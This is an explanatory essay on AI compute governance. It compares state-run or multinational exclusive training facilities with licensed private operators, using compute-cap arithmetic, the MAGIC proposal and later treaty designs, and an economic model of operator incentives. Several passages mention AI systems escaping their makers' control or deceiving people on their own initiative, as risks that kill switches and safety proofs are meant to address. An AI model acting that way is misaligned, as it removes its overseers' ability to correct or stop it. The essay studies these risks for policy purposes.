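# Publicly or internationally operated facilities as the only permitted large AI clusters

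## Large AI clusters and who may be allowed to run them

Some proposals to restrict AI development would ban very large concentrations of AI chips except in facilities that one or more governments control. Such a site is an exclusive facility, meaning it may exceed limits that bind everyone else. One government oversees a state-run facility, while several states oversee a multinational facility under a treaty or charter. The main alternative is a licensed market, in which private operators may also exceed the limits if they hold a licence and meet its conditions. Private companies own all five of the world's largest known AI data centres, so either system would considerably change how such sites are run today.

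### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. One chip can do little with a large model, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster that works on a single task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that functions as one system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice, developers keep the chips close together because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

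Developers use this computing power, or compute, for training and inference. In training, the cluster builds a model by processing a vast body of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inference means running the finished model for users, often in many copies at once. Training is the most compute-intensive part of building a model, but inference for a popular service can also occupy thousands of chips.

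The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is easy to confuse with the total compute of a training run, which is measured in FLOP however long the run lasts.

### Why a tool-only regime limits compute

A tool-only regime allows narrow or bounded AI systems, such as a program that reads medical scans, and forbids general, autonomous ones. Enforcing that line directly would be hard because a model's behaviour shows whether it is general, and regulators can't observe that behaviour until somebody has trained the model. By then the developer may have copied the model file.

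Compute offers an earlier point of control. Larger training runs have so far produced more capable general models with some regularity. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why hardware is easier to police than software. Large clusters draw enough power to be detectable, governments can keep chips from a user but can hardly do the same with an algorithm, compute can be counted, and a small number of companies control key steps in making AI chips. A tool-only regime would therefore set a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that may be used to train one model.

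The compute cap is an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large narrow models are harmless and some small ones are dangerous. Sastry and colleagues list dangerous small models among the limits of regulating AI through compute, along with progress in algorithms, which lets developers get the same capability from less compute. A cap that excluded general systems in one year might admit them a few years later unless the regulator kept lowering it.

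A compute cap is hard to verify because it governs what an operator does inside a building. An operator with a hundred thousand linked chips could break the cap in an afternoon and file a false report. The second rule, a concentration limit, restricts how many chips anyone may link or house together. This is easier to check, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what they were used to calculate. Sastry and colleagues describe a technical variant in which physical limits on the connections between chips enforce the cap.

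### A cap converted into chips

Suppose that a regime caps training at 10^24 FLOP. A chip of the H100 class performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at peak. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another; 40% is a reasonable assumption. The conversion then runs as follows:

- 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second
- 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day
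- 10^24 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A developer could use those chip-days by running about 965 chips for 30 days, or half as many for 60. The figure depends on numerical precision, so legislators would have to specify the precision in a statute. An H100 calculates nearly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so an 8-bit run would need roughly half the chips at the same utilisation.

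A concentration limit would make very large runs slow. By the same arithmetic, if nobody could link more than 1,000 such chips, a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would take 29 days, and one at 10^26 FLOP would take almost eight years. An operator could still complete the larger run in principle, but eight years is long enough for inspectors to notice and for the hardware to become obsolete.

Existing sites are far larger than this. The newest figures come from *AI data centers*, a database that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits and last updated on 23 November 2026. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, a site in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, as the largest, with computing capacity equal to 1,475,000 H100s and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. The 965 chips in the example are about 1/1,500 of that capacity. If all of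 Colossus 2 worked on one run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour and about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 30 days.

Those last figures are upper bounds on what the site does. Epoch counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart), whether or not cables join them, so one data centre may contain several clusters. A site can also run many jobs in parallel for different users, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The figures are also estimates, and Epoch expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The existing sites would still exceed a limit of 1,000 chips, since even a data centre one-hundredth the size of Colossus 2 would exceed it many times over.

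According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The longer a government waited to adopt a concentration limit, the more existing hardware the limit would make illegal.

### Why there has to be an exception, and who could hold it

A limit this low would restrict a lot of work that a tool-only regime is not meant to ban. Inference is the clearest example. A permitted medical or translation system with a hundred million users needs many chips, and a provider that may not house more than 1,000 together must spread them over many small sites at extra cost. Some scientific models may need training runs above the cap. The limit could also restrict safety research, since studying how very large models fail requires large models. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, notes that an international AI safety laboratory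 would need its own data centres and high-performance computing.

So the regime needs someone who is allowed to exceed the limits. In a licensed market, private operators can apply for that permission. The regulator could license a site, a company or each large run separately, and could attach conditions. Several mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues list would work as conditions: mandatory reports of training compute, a registry of chips, workload monitoring that protects trade secrets, and multiparty control, under which a risky run cannot start until more than one party consents. An operator that broke the conditions would lose its licence.

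Under reservation, by contrast, the law forbids everyone to exceed the limits except a named public or multinational facility. Companies and universities can request computing time there as customers, but they cannot qualify to build their own facility. The two systems differ in whether a private party can ever hold the right to run a large cluster, and in whether the state that enforces the limits also runs a large cluster itself. They can be equally strict, because all the conditions in the previous paragraph could also bind a public operator.

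The line between licensed private facilities and public ones is not always sharp. If a licensing authority grants only one licence, the result is close to an exclusive facility in private hands. A state may also own a facility and pay a company or non-profit to manage it day to day, which is known as contractor operation. The staff, and perhaps the habits, would then be those of a private laboratory, but the state would keep the right to exceed the limits.

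### Three questions inside "CERN for AI"

Much of the writing on public AI facilities uses the phrase "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The phrase conflates three questions: who owns the facility, who operates it, and whether the law forbids others from building one.

Twelve European countries set up CERN, the model for the phrase, by a binding treaty, as Science|Business recounts, because none of them could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone. Chatham House says that 23 member states now pay for it and that it is governed by a council on which each state has one vote. CERN owns and runs its accelerators. On the third question, CERN is not exclusive. No treaty forbids anyone else to build an accelerator, and the United States ran a large rival machine near Chicago for decades. CERN is the only laboratory of its size because the machines are so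 expensive.

In the private sector, one company sometimes owns a large AI cluster and another uses it. According to the table that Epoch AI publishes with its growth figures, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana that the AI company Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2. A law that transferred these buildings to a government would not by itself settle who decides what runs in them.

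Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, comes closest to treating exclusivity as a separate question. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"* lists the choices that any such project faces, including how far it consolidates AI development and how far it complements existing efforts that continue alongside it. He doubts whether he will keep using the term "CERN for AI", because different choices lead to very different outcomes.

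Other surveys of the field have found the same disagreement. The EU Science Diplomacy Alliance describes "multiple, and in part clashing, visions". RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (August 2025) found no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body, and sorted earlier writers' visions into five concepts. RAND proposes to judge the five using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for assessing the pressure an organisation faces from rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. This suits an organisation that has to compete, but it fits an exclusive facility badly because a legal prohibition removes lawful domestic rivals and new entrants. The remaining concerns are foreign states outside the agreement and people who break the law.

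The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that works on international governance, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the label. It found at least four purposes among them: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models (the most capable at the time). The first three make little sense without other developers to counterbalance, supply models for testing, or compete with. Only the joint project could exclude other developers, though it could also work alongside them.

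CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, from a European network of AI researchers that has promoted the idea since 2018, calls for investment in "publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure" but does not propose banning private clusters. Scientific advisers to the European Commission want a distributed facility that gives academics more computing power, Science|Business reports. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has used the phrase "CERN for AI" for "gigafactories", very large data centres meant to strengthen European industry. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that a spokeswoman described the reference to CERN as symbolic. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a detailed European blueprint, likewise describes a public project meant to stimulate European technology.

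The same holds outside the European debate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" to develop advanced AI together, arguing in part that industry has an unmet need for reliable systems. This argument assumes that the partnership would seek customers in a market that still exists. Chatham House goes further and expects that its safety laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems, and would depend on commercial laboratories for information about them.

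Few plans would make a public or international facility the only one permitted. One, published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), would centralise frontier training runs in a single international facility. Another, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would make high-risk AI development illegal for everyone else. Governments can build a laboratory without restricting anyone else, but to make it exclusive they also need a second institution, with inspectors and penalties that reach places where the laboratory has no staff. The Future of Life Institute's plan pairs the facility with a monitoring agency and restrictions on chip imports, so that only countries with verifiable commitments to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) makes a similar distinction in general terms, separating a body that sets standards and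 possibly monitors compliance from a collaborative that spreads access to advanced AI and from a joint safety project.

### Four criteria for comparing the systems

Any comparison of exclusive facilities with licensed private operators needs a common standard, and four criteria cover most of what the two sides dispute.

Legitimacy is the degree to which the people and states bound by the limits have good reason to accept the authority of whoever may exceed them. It depends on who has a vote, who can appeal, and who shares in the benefits. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute, and an exclusive facility concentrates it by design. A licensed market can also lack legitimacy if a few companies capture the regulator or if no newcomer can afford to meet the conditions.

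Security means protecting the chips, the trained models and the knowledge of how to build them from theft, sabotage and misuse, by insiders as well as foreign spies. A licensed market is only as secure as its weakest licensee, because a thief needs just one copy of a model.

Efficiency is how much useful permitted work a system produces for the money and time it uses. Spending on construction and electricity counts against it, as do delays, idle chips and the value of projects the operator turns away.

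Verifiability is how confident outsiders can be that the permitted facilities run only what the rules allow and that nobody has an undeclared cluster, meaning one above the limit that its owner hides from inspectors. Evidence for the first comes from inside known buildings, but checking the second requires searching everywhere else. Power consumption and chip sales are the obvious places to start.

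## Proposals that reserve advanced AI to one institution

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving a single institution a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI, with a treaty banning such development everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people can. Several later proposals start from the MAGIC design. Some enlarge the monopoly, and others exempt no laboratory from the ban.

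### What MAGIC would be

Hausenloy and colleagues object to plans for regulating AI in which inspectors test a model after a company has built it. They argue that a model might acquire dangerous abilities during training, so somebody has to watch the training run and be able to stop it. They conclude that all such training belongs in one central facility and that governments must ban it elsewhere.

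The need to supervise training runs does not by itself justify a monopoly, because a licensing authority could also put inspectors inside each private laboratory and let them halt a run. Hausenloy and colleagues' case for a monopoly rests more on the pressure that competition would put on monitored laboratories than on the difficulty of monitoring them. They expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax": a system with firm limits will be less capable and less profitable than one without them, so a company that builds it will lose ground to a rival that doesn't. A laboratory without rivals could accept the lower capability and profit.

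The consortium would be the only organisation legally allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. It would focus on safety by developing new kinds of model that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits, instead of enlarging today's opaque ones. Its facilities would be among the most secure on Earth. Any state could join the treaty, and all members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to observe the ban on training such models elsewhere, but only a small, carefully selected group to take part in the most advanced research.

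Proposals to reserve advanced AI to one institution cite historical precedents that each support one part of the plan. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, the Manhattan Project kept a huge weapons programme secret, and CERN concentrates costly equipment in one place. None combined a worldwide ban with an exemption for one developer.

### Two thresholds and the figure of 10^24

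MAGIC's rules would set two thresholds for the total FLOP used in a training run. The government of the country where a run takes place would closely monitor runs above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", and require reports and regular audits. The law would prohibit runs above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", by default, and only MAGIC could carry them out. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP for the Horizon Threshold but give no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

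The proposed cap was strict even in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit, and GPT-4 was already in public use when the MAGIC paper appeared. The cap would have pushed private training below the level it had already reached, although a ban on training runs does not by itself restrict models that companies have already trained. The cap is also one hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, which Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra regulatory scrutiny.

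Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had needed 8.1 × 10^25 at the start. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^22. A dozen H100 chips at 40% utilisation could finish a run of that size in a month, and satellites could not detect so few chips.

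Each annual cut to the cap would also extend MAGIC's monopoly to work that companies and universities had done lawfully, even if MAGIC did nothing new.

### From cloud providers to chips

At first, the member states would leave most of the enforcement to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Each state would order the providers in its territory to refuse any training run above the cap, and members would verify one another's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues think this requires no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons.

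The arrangement depends on developers renting their computers from other companies. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, so an order that applied only to companies renting out computers would not cover it. The law would also have to cover companies that train on their own computers, and those companies would then be reporting on themselves.

For the longer term, Hausenloy and colleagues propose hardware controls. When they wrote, nobody tracked AI chips after sale unless the chips fell under American export controls. They cite compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a leading model. They expect that number to rise as chips become cheaper and more powerful. MAGIC's members would therefore set up a chip directory and refuse chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states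 that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules.

This second step goes beyond a cap on training, because controls on chips determine who may have a cluster, whatever its purpose.

### Growth in stages

MAGIC's scientists would experiment with the largest models of the day, which in 2023 meant models like GPT-4, and look for designs that are easier to interpret and have firmer limits. They would first try to build a provably safe system as capable as existing ones. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

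GPT-4 was already far over the cap, so a laboratory training new models of that class would be using its exemption from the start. Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain what would count as proof of safety under the stopping rule or who would judge it.

The paper's discussion of benefits describes the early years somewhat differently. There, MAGIC can begin with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It would move on to general systems only after the narrow ones had automated research in their fields, and only if its systems seemed safe enough. The two accounts are compatible if MAGIC studies general models internally but releases only the results of narrow ones. But a treaty would have to specify what the laboratory may train in its first year, and the paper does not settle whether that includes general models.

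Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that one central laboratory might be bad at safety research, since many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat reduce security and control. In some versions MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", a central store of computing power that people could use remotely while its operators monitored them. Such a system would be fairly similar to a licensed market with ten licences, differing mainly in that there would be no private profit and nobody else could apply.

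### Later designs on four points

Five later designs change parts of this one. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) includes MAGIC in a broader policy programme. Miotti wrote the paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the 2025 date is that of a later copy. He founded and heads ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, which published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. That plan aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. It would then build stable international institutions and, in a last phase, the scientific foundations for "transformative AI under human control".

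Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading Western AI companies that would gradually take over the largest training runs. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and gather most frontier computing power into a few sites under its supervision. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt superintelligence development until it can proceed safely.

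| Design | What it restricts | Who runs the exempt facility | What the facility may train | What outsiders may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | A treaty organisation | Narrow systems, then general ones after proof of safety | Train below the cap, under national oversight near it |
| *Taking control* (Miotti) | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | MAGIC | More powerful systems after strong evidence of safety | Train freely below a lower line, and above it with evidence of safety |
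| *A Narrow Path* | Development that leads to superintelligence, for 20 years | An international laboratory, GUARD | Controllable transformative AI is the aim of the last phase | Work that does not risk superintelligence |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Sales of the newest AI chips | The US government, its allies and private partners | The largest models of each generation, up to AGI | Train smaller models, or use and adapt the partnership's |
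| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Most frontier compute, including inference | An international organisation | Advanced AI that it can make safe, and AI for defence | Run its models for approved, monitored uses |
| MIRI team's agreement | Large training runs and dangerous research | No exempt facility | Nothing above the limits | Keep using current, safe AI |

Most of these plans do not forbid large clusters. Under MAGIC, a company could keep a hundred thousand linked chips if it used them only for inference and for training runs below the cap. The 2026 strategy is the only one of the six that relies mainly on moving hardware into supervised sites, starting with existing large training centres. The MIRI team's agreement relies more on limits set in FLOP, verified by tracking chips and checking their use. This requires monitoring but not public operation, so a private owner could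 keep running a data centre as long as inspectors could establish what the chips were doing.

Belfield proposes to achieve exclusivity through chip sales rather than a ban. Chip makers would sell their most advanced products preferentially, and perhaps at some point only, to the partnership. Once the partnership had trained a model on them and moved on to the next generation, it could pass the older chips to approved organisations in the participating countries. Outsiders would stay about one generation behind, which he puts at one or two years. MAGIC's cap falls as algorithms improve, so that the abilities of outside systems stay roughly level, whereas Belfield's plan would let outsiders' hardware improve with every generation. Companies would also keep the chips they already own, since the plan controls only new sales.

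The proposals also differ in purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly so that its holder can develop AI slowly. Belfield wants the United States and its allies to keep a clear lead while sharing the cost, and his partnership would train frontier models "on the path to AGI". The lead is also meant to give them time for safety work, but his plan doesn't limit what the partnership may build, so it would need a further rule to fit a tool-only regime.

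Belfield's plan is also the closest of the six to contractor operation. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, with one lead private contractor and subcontractors from several allied countries. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. He ranks the plan against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven properties. He places it first on five (legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoidance of an adversarial race, and resistance to misuse), second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The ranking is his own judgement, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate. It leaves out a licensed market in which inspectors watch several private projects.

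Of these proposals, *Taking control* most clearly combines exclusivity with licensing. Miotti keeps MAGIC's two thresholds but makes the rules between them much stricter. Before starting work above the lower one, a "danger threshold" for which he gives no figure, a company would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that it was keeping the risk of extinction acceptably low. This amounts to a licensed market, with work above the upper threshold reserved for MAGIC. Besides doing research, MAGIC would certify national regulators and set both thresholds, and so decide which work only it could do. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a set of procedures for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use, which officials would practise in regular drills.

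*A Narrow Path* is harder to classify, because it prohibits kinds of AI system as well as amounts of compute. One prohibition bars AIs that improve other AIs. In a discussion of the plan's announcement, its writers explained that this covers only systems that a computer has found by mathematical optimisation, not software that people write by hand. A reader objected that modern systems such as ChatGPT are all found by optimisation, so the exemption may help AI developers less than it sounds. The plan can also look like a proposal for a monopoly. Another reader took the core idea to be a kind of Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell subscriptions as companies do.

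### If nobody can build it safely

A compute cap at this level rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build general AI safely. If that is true, an international laboratory would not know how either, and exempting it would permit the work that the cap is meant to prevent. A system that escaped its makers' control would be no less dangerous because they were civil servants or because many governments had signed the laboratory's charter.

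Setting a specific cap makes the exemption harder to justify. If runs somewhat above the cap are safe, governments will ask why their own urgent projects have to stay below it. If nobody can tell whether such runs are safe, the exempt laboratory should not attempt them. The exemption is also harder to explain politically than a rule that binds everyone, because it bans an activity as too dangerous for the world and then assigns it to a favoured institution.

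A compute cap that binds thousands of developers has to allow for the most careless of them, and for better algorithms that arrive before the next revision. A sensible regulator would therefore set it well below the point of real danger, so some training runs above it will be safe under close supervision. GPT-4 is evidence of this, since OpenAI trained it with twenty times the proposed limit and nobody lost control of it. This margin justifies a limited exemption for runs in a range that people have already explored, but not open-ended growth beyond that range.

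Hausenloy and colleagues would have the laboratory advance in small stages, each of which must produce proof before the next begins. But they also stress, quoting the head of Anthropic, that current models develop unexpected abilities, some of which become apparent only after millions of people have used the models. A sealed laboratory that releases nothing until it has proof would lose this way of discovering them, so its tests would have to be better than the ones companies now use.

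Miotti concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", but he gives examples of what might serve as proof. A company might show that it understands how a system reaches its conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that defeating its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He also points to nuclear regulation, where American authorities set numerical limits on the added cancer risk for people who live near a reactor. Reactor engineers can use past records to estimate how often a valve or pump fails, but no comparable record exists for a kind of system that nobody has built.

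Taken literally, MAGIC's stopping rule would halt its work at the first stage until somebody made a breakthrough. That position is coherent and makes the exemption much less alarming, but it also makes the exemption much less useful, and the people in charge would be under constant pressure to accept weaker evidence. *Taking control* leaves the decision to proceed to world leaders and MAGIC's own researchers, and the researchers would have joined to do the work.

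Successful research at MAGIC could also make the world outside more dangerous, even if the laboratory never lost control of a model. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a laboratory looking for safer designs might learn to get the same capability from a smaller opaque model. Anyone who applied that method to the largest existing models would obtain a far more capable system. They conclude that MAGIC would have to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

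Limiting the facility's mandate to narrow systems would better answer the objection. A protein or weather model may need a lot of compute, but there is little reason to fear that it will pursue its own plans, and a tool-only regime exists to protect this kind of AI. MAGIC as written treats narrow systems as a first stage, so the treaty would have to restrict the facility to them permanently. Inspectors would then have to check what the facility trained as well as how much compute it used.

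The narrow mandate makes the exception easier to defend but weakens the case for reserving it to a public body. If the exempt runs are harmless, a private laboratory could carry them out under the same inspection. The remaining reasons for a monopoly are the convenience of checking such runs in one place and perhaps a reluctance to let companies own clusters that they could quickly turn to forbidden work.

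The last reply is to accept the objection and allow no exception. The MIRI team takes this position for as long as its proposed halt lasts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has a similar aim. Its preamble calls for action to prevent the creation of superintelligence "under present conditions", so the ban could end if conditions changed. Critics can ask how anyone would know when to end it if no laboratory may train a large model. But researchers could still study the existing large models, which were trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and this weakens the argument that safety research needs an exempt facility to train new ones.

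The objection therefore succeeds against a laboratory that is allowed to build ever larger general systems by relying on tests that do not yet exist. It is weak against an exempt facility for narrow systems, or one that is only allowed to reproduce and study systems others have already built.

### Where ControlAI stands in 2026

Miotti helped write the MAGIC proposal. In the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, he called for an international prohibition on superintelligence and described it as the only solution. He did not mention MAGIC or any other exempt laboratory, either to support or to withdraw the idea.

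His reasoning leaves little room for a multinational laboratory. He sees no technical solution in sight that would keep people in control of AI vastly smarter than themselves, and he argues that no country has an interest in any actor developing it, "including itself". However, a ban on superintelligence is narrower than a ban on every training run above 10^24 FLOP, and a laboratory that stopped short of superintelligence would not break it. *Taking control* also put national caps first and the consortium later, so one would expect even someone who still wanted MAGIC to start by campaigning for prohibition. It is unclear from the article whether ControlAI still wants MAGIC.

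### Whether the rule covers ordinary use

Hausenloy and colleagues expect most current uses of AI, including medical imaging and fraud detection, to continue undisturbed under MAGIC. This is plausible because MAGIC's cap applies to training runs. A limit on chip concentration would also cover inference, because it applies to chips regardless of their use.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. By a common rule of thumb, a training run of 10^24 FLOP suits a model with about 90 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Running such a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. Suppose that 100 million people use the model and that each accounts for 10,000 tokens a day, including the documents they feed into it:

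- 2 × 90 billion = 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token
- 100 million users × 10,000 tokens = 10^12 tokens per day
- 1.8 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP per day

The service would use more compute in less than six days than it took to train the model, without coming close to breaching the training cap. If an H100 achieves 10% of its peak speed on this kind of work, the service needs about 21,000 chips, 21 times the limit of 1,000 in the earlier example. It would still exceed the limit if each person used it a tenth as much.

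The effect on a service that runs an AI model for users depends on whether the law limits how many chips may be linked together or how many may be housed at one site. A model of 90 billion parameters fits into the memory of a handful of H100s, so an operator can answer users with thousands of small, separate groups of chips. A limit on linking would hardly affect such a service. But an operator could turn 21,000 chips in one building into a large cluster by adding cables and switches, so a cautious regulator would want to limit housing as well. The service would then have to spread over 21 or more sites or move into the exclusive facility.

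A cap on training alone misses part of what makes AI powerful, because developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer, and can run thousands of copies on one project. The 2026 strategy therefore concentrates compute for both training and inference. States would run the organisation's models on computers that it tracks, for uses that it has approved, and would regain control over a larger share of the hardware as the situation became more stable.

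Belfield describes two less centralised ways to serve users. The partnership could keep the model at its own site and let people in the member countries query it over the internet. Or it could send the model to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would adapt it and sell access, while training remained exclusive to the partnership. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Just as somebody has to make sure that the power stations do not divert the fuel, somebody would have to make sure that the licensees did not copy the model or retrain it for dangerous purposes.

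Private owners could keep their chips under a regime that limits inference. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes global limits on both training and inference, with controls on how the hardware is used. Under one control, a "governor" authorises a certain number of FLOP, hours or tokens, and the user needs new permission when they run out. If the allowances are small, the authority can switch a model off by declining to renew them. Another control limits how fast a model may run.

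Such limits require a way to add up the compute used in training and inference. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* counts every computation whose result, if different, could have changed a given model output. This includes answering the question, training the model and preparing the data. If a developer trained a small model on text written by a much larger one, the larger model's compute would also count, although a cap on single training runs would not cover it.

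A legislature that wants an exclusive facility thus has to decide early whether to reserve one kind of research or most of the hardware on which AI runs. A laboratory used only for training runs above 10^24 FLOP could close for a month without the public noticing, but closing a facility that also ran the permitted medical and translation systems would disrupt services people use. The operator of the second facility would also have to decide every day whose work to run first.

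## Whether a public operator would be more careful than a private licensee

Hausenloy and colleagues expect a laboratory without commercial rivals to accept the drawbacks of safer designs. Their argument concerns competition rather than ownership, since a company can hold a monopoly and public agencies can compete with one another. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) address ownership in *The Proper Scope of Government*, where they analyse when a government should provide a service with its own employees rather than pay a contractor. Their main example is prisons.

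### What a contract leaves out

If a government could write a contract that covered every situation, it would get the same service from a company as from its own staff, but real contracts have gaps. American accreditation standards for prisons, for instance, specify 120 hours of training in a guard's first year but contain little about how good the training must be. Whoever owns the facility, or holds the right to run it for the time being, decides whatever the contract does not mention. Hart and colleagues call this power the residual right of control.

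In their model, one manager runs the facility and can put effort into two things. Effort e goes into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e). Effort i goes into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after its costs. The government can observe all of this but could not prove it to a court, so it cannot put it in an enforceable contract. Three sums then matter:

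- the net gain to society: c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i
- the private owner's gain: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i
- the public manager's gain: ½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving and does not count the damage b(e) when deciding what to cut. To earn anything from an improvement, he must persuade the government to pay for it, and under the model's assumptions they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both cost cuts and improvements. His share of the gain also depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1, which is low if the government could take his idea and hire somebody else to carry it out.

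The private owner cuts costs too far and puts too little effort into improving quality, while the public manager puts too little effort into either cutting costs or improving quality. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower.

### A saving of $10 million

Suppose that the operator of a large AI cluster could save $10 million a year by having fewer engineers watch its systems during training. The change would raise the yearly chance of a $30 billion accident by one in a thousand, which is an expected harm of $30 million. The licence requires "adequate" monitoring, and no inspector could prove that the smaller team is inadequate. (The basic model of Hart and colleagues excludes cuts that do more damage than they save, although they say that such cases are easy to analyse.)

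A private licensee gains $10 million by making the cut, but the cut costs other people $30 million, so society loses $20 million. A public manager could not keep the saving, so he has no reason to propose the cut. He would also need his ministry's approval, which a ministry that understood the risk would refuse.

The public manager also has little reason to propose anything else. For example, a better monitoring method might be worth $30 million to society but take $10 million worth of the manager's effort to develop. If λ is one half, the public manager would receive a quarter of the gain, or $7.5 million, and would not develop the method. A private contractor would receive half, or $15 million, and would develop it.

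An AI licensee has less incentive to improve safety than that contractor. The contractor's customer is the government, which can pay extra for a safer prison. The licensee sells to businesses and the public, and a regulator normally has no budget to buy additional safety. Unless customers will pay more for a safer operator, the licensee gets none of the $30 million. So for harms that fall on outsiders, the private operator may lose its advantage in improving quality but keep its excessive incentive to cut costs.

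### When a licence is enough

A licence is enough if the regulator can write the missing condition, or can make the licensee bear the cost of a dangerous shortcut.

Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and then test it, and for rubbish collection, because using a cheaper crew does little damage. Narrow AI systems may often resemble one of these cases. Training runs for more general systems do not yet resemble either, because Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to show that such a system is safe.

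Liability can substitute for a written condition when the company could afford to pay for the accident. If the licensee had to pay for the whole $30 billion accident, its expected cost would be $30 million a year and it would keep the engineers. But a company with assets of $5 billion cannot pay more than that, so its expected cost is only $5 million a year and it would still save money by cutting the engineers.

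The regulator can also threaten to shut down the machines. Suppose a shutdown would cost the licensee $1 billion. If the cut made a shutdown one percentage point more likely, the expected loss of $10 million would cancel the saving. This requires a regulator that can act on suspicion. If it has to prove a breach of the licence first, the threat does not deter conduct that the licence fails to describe.

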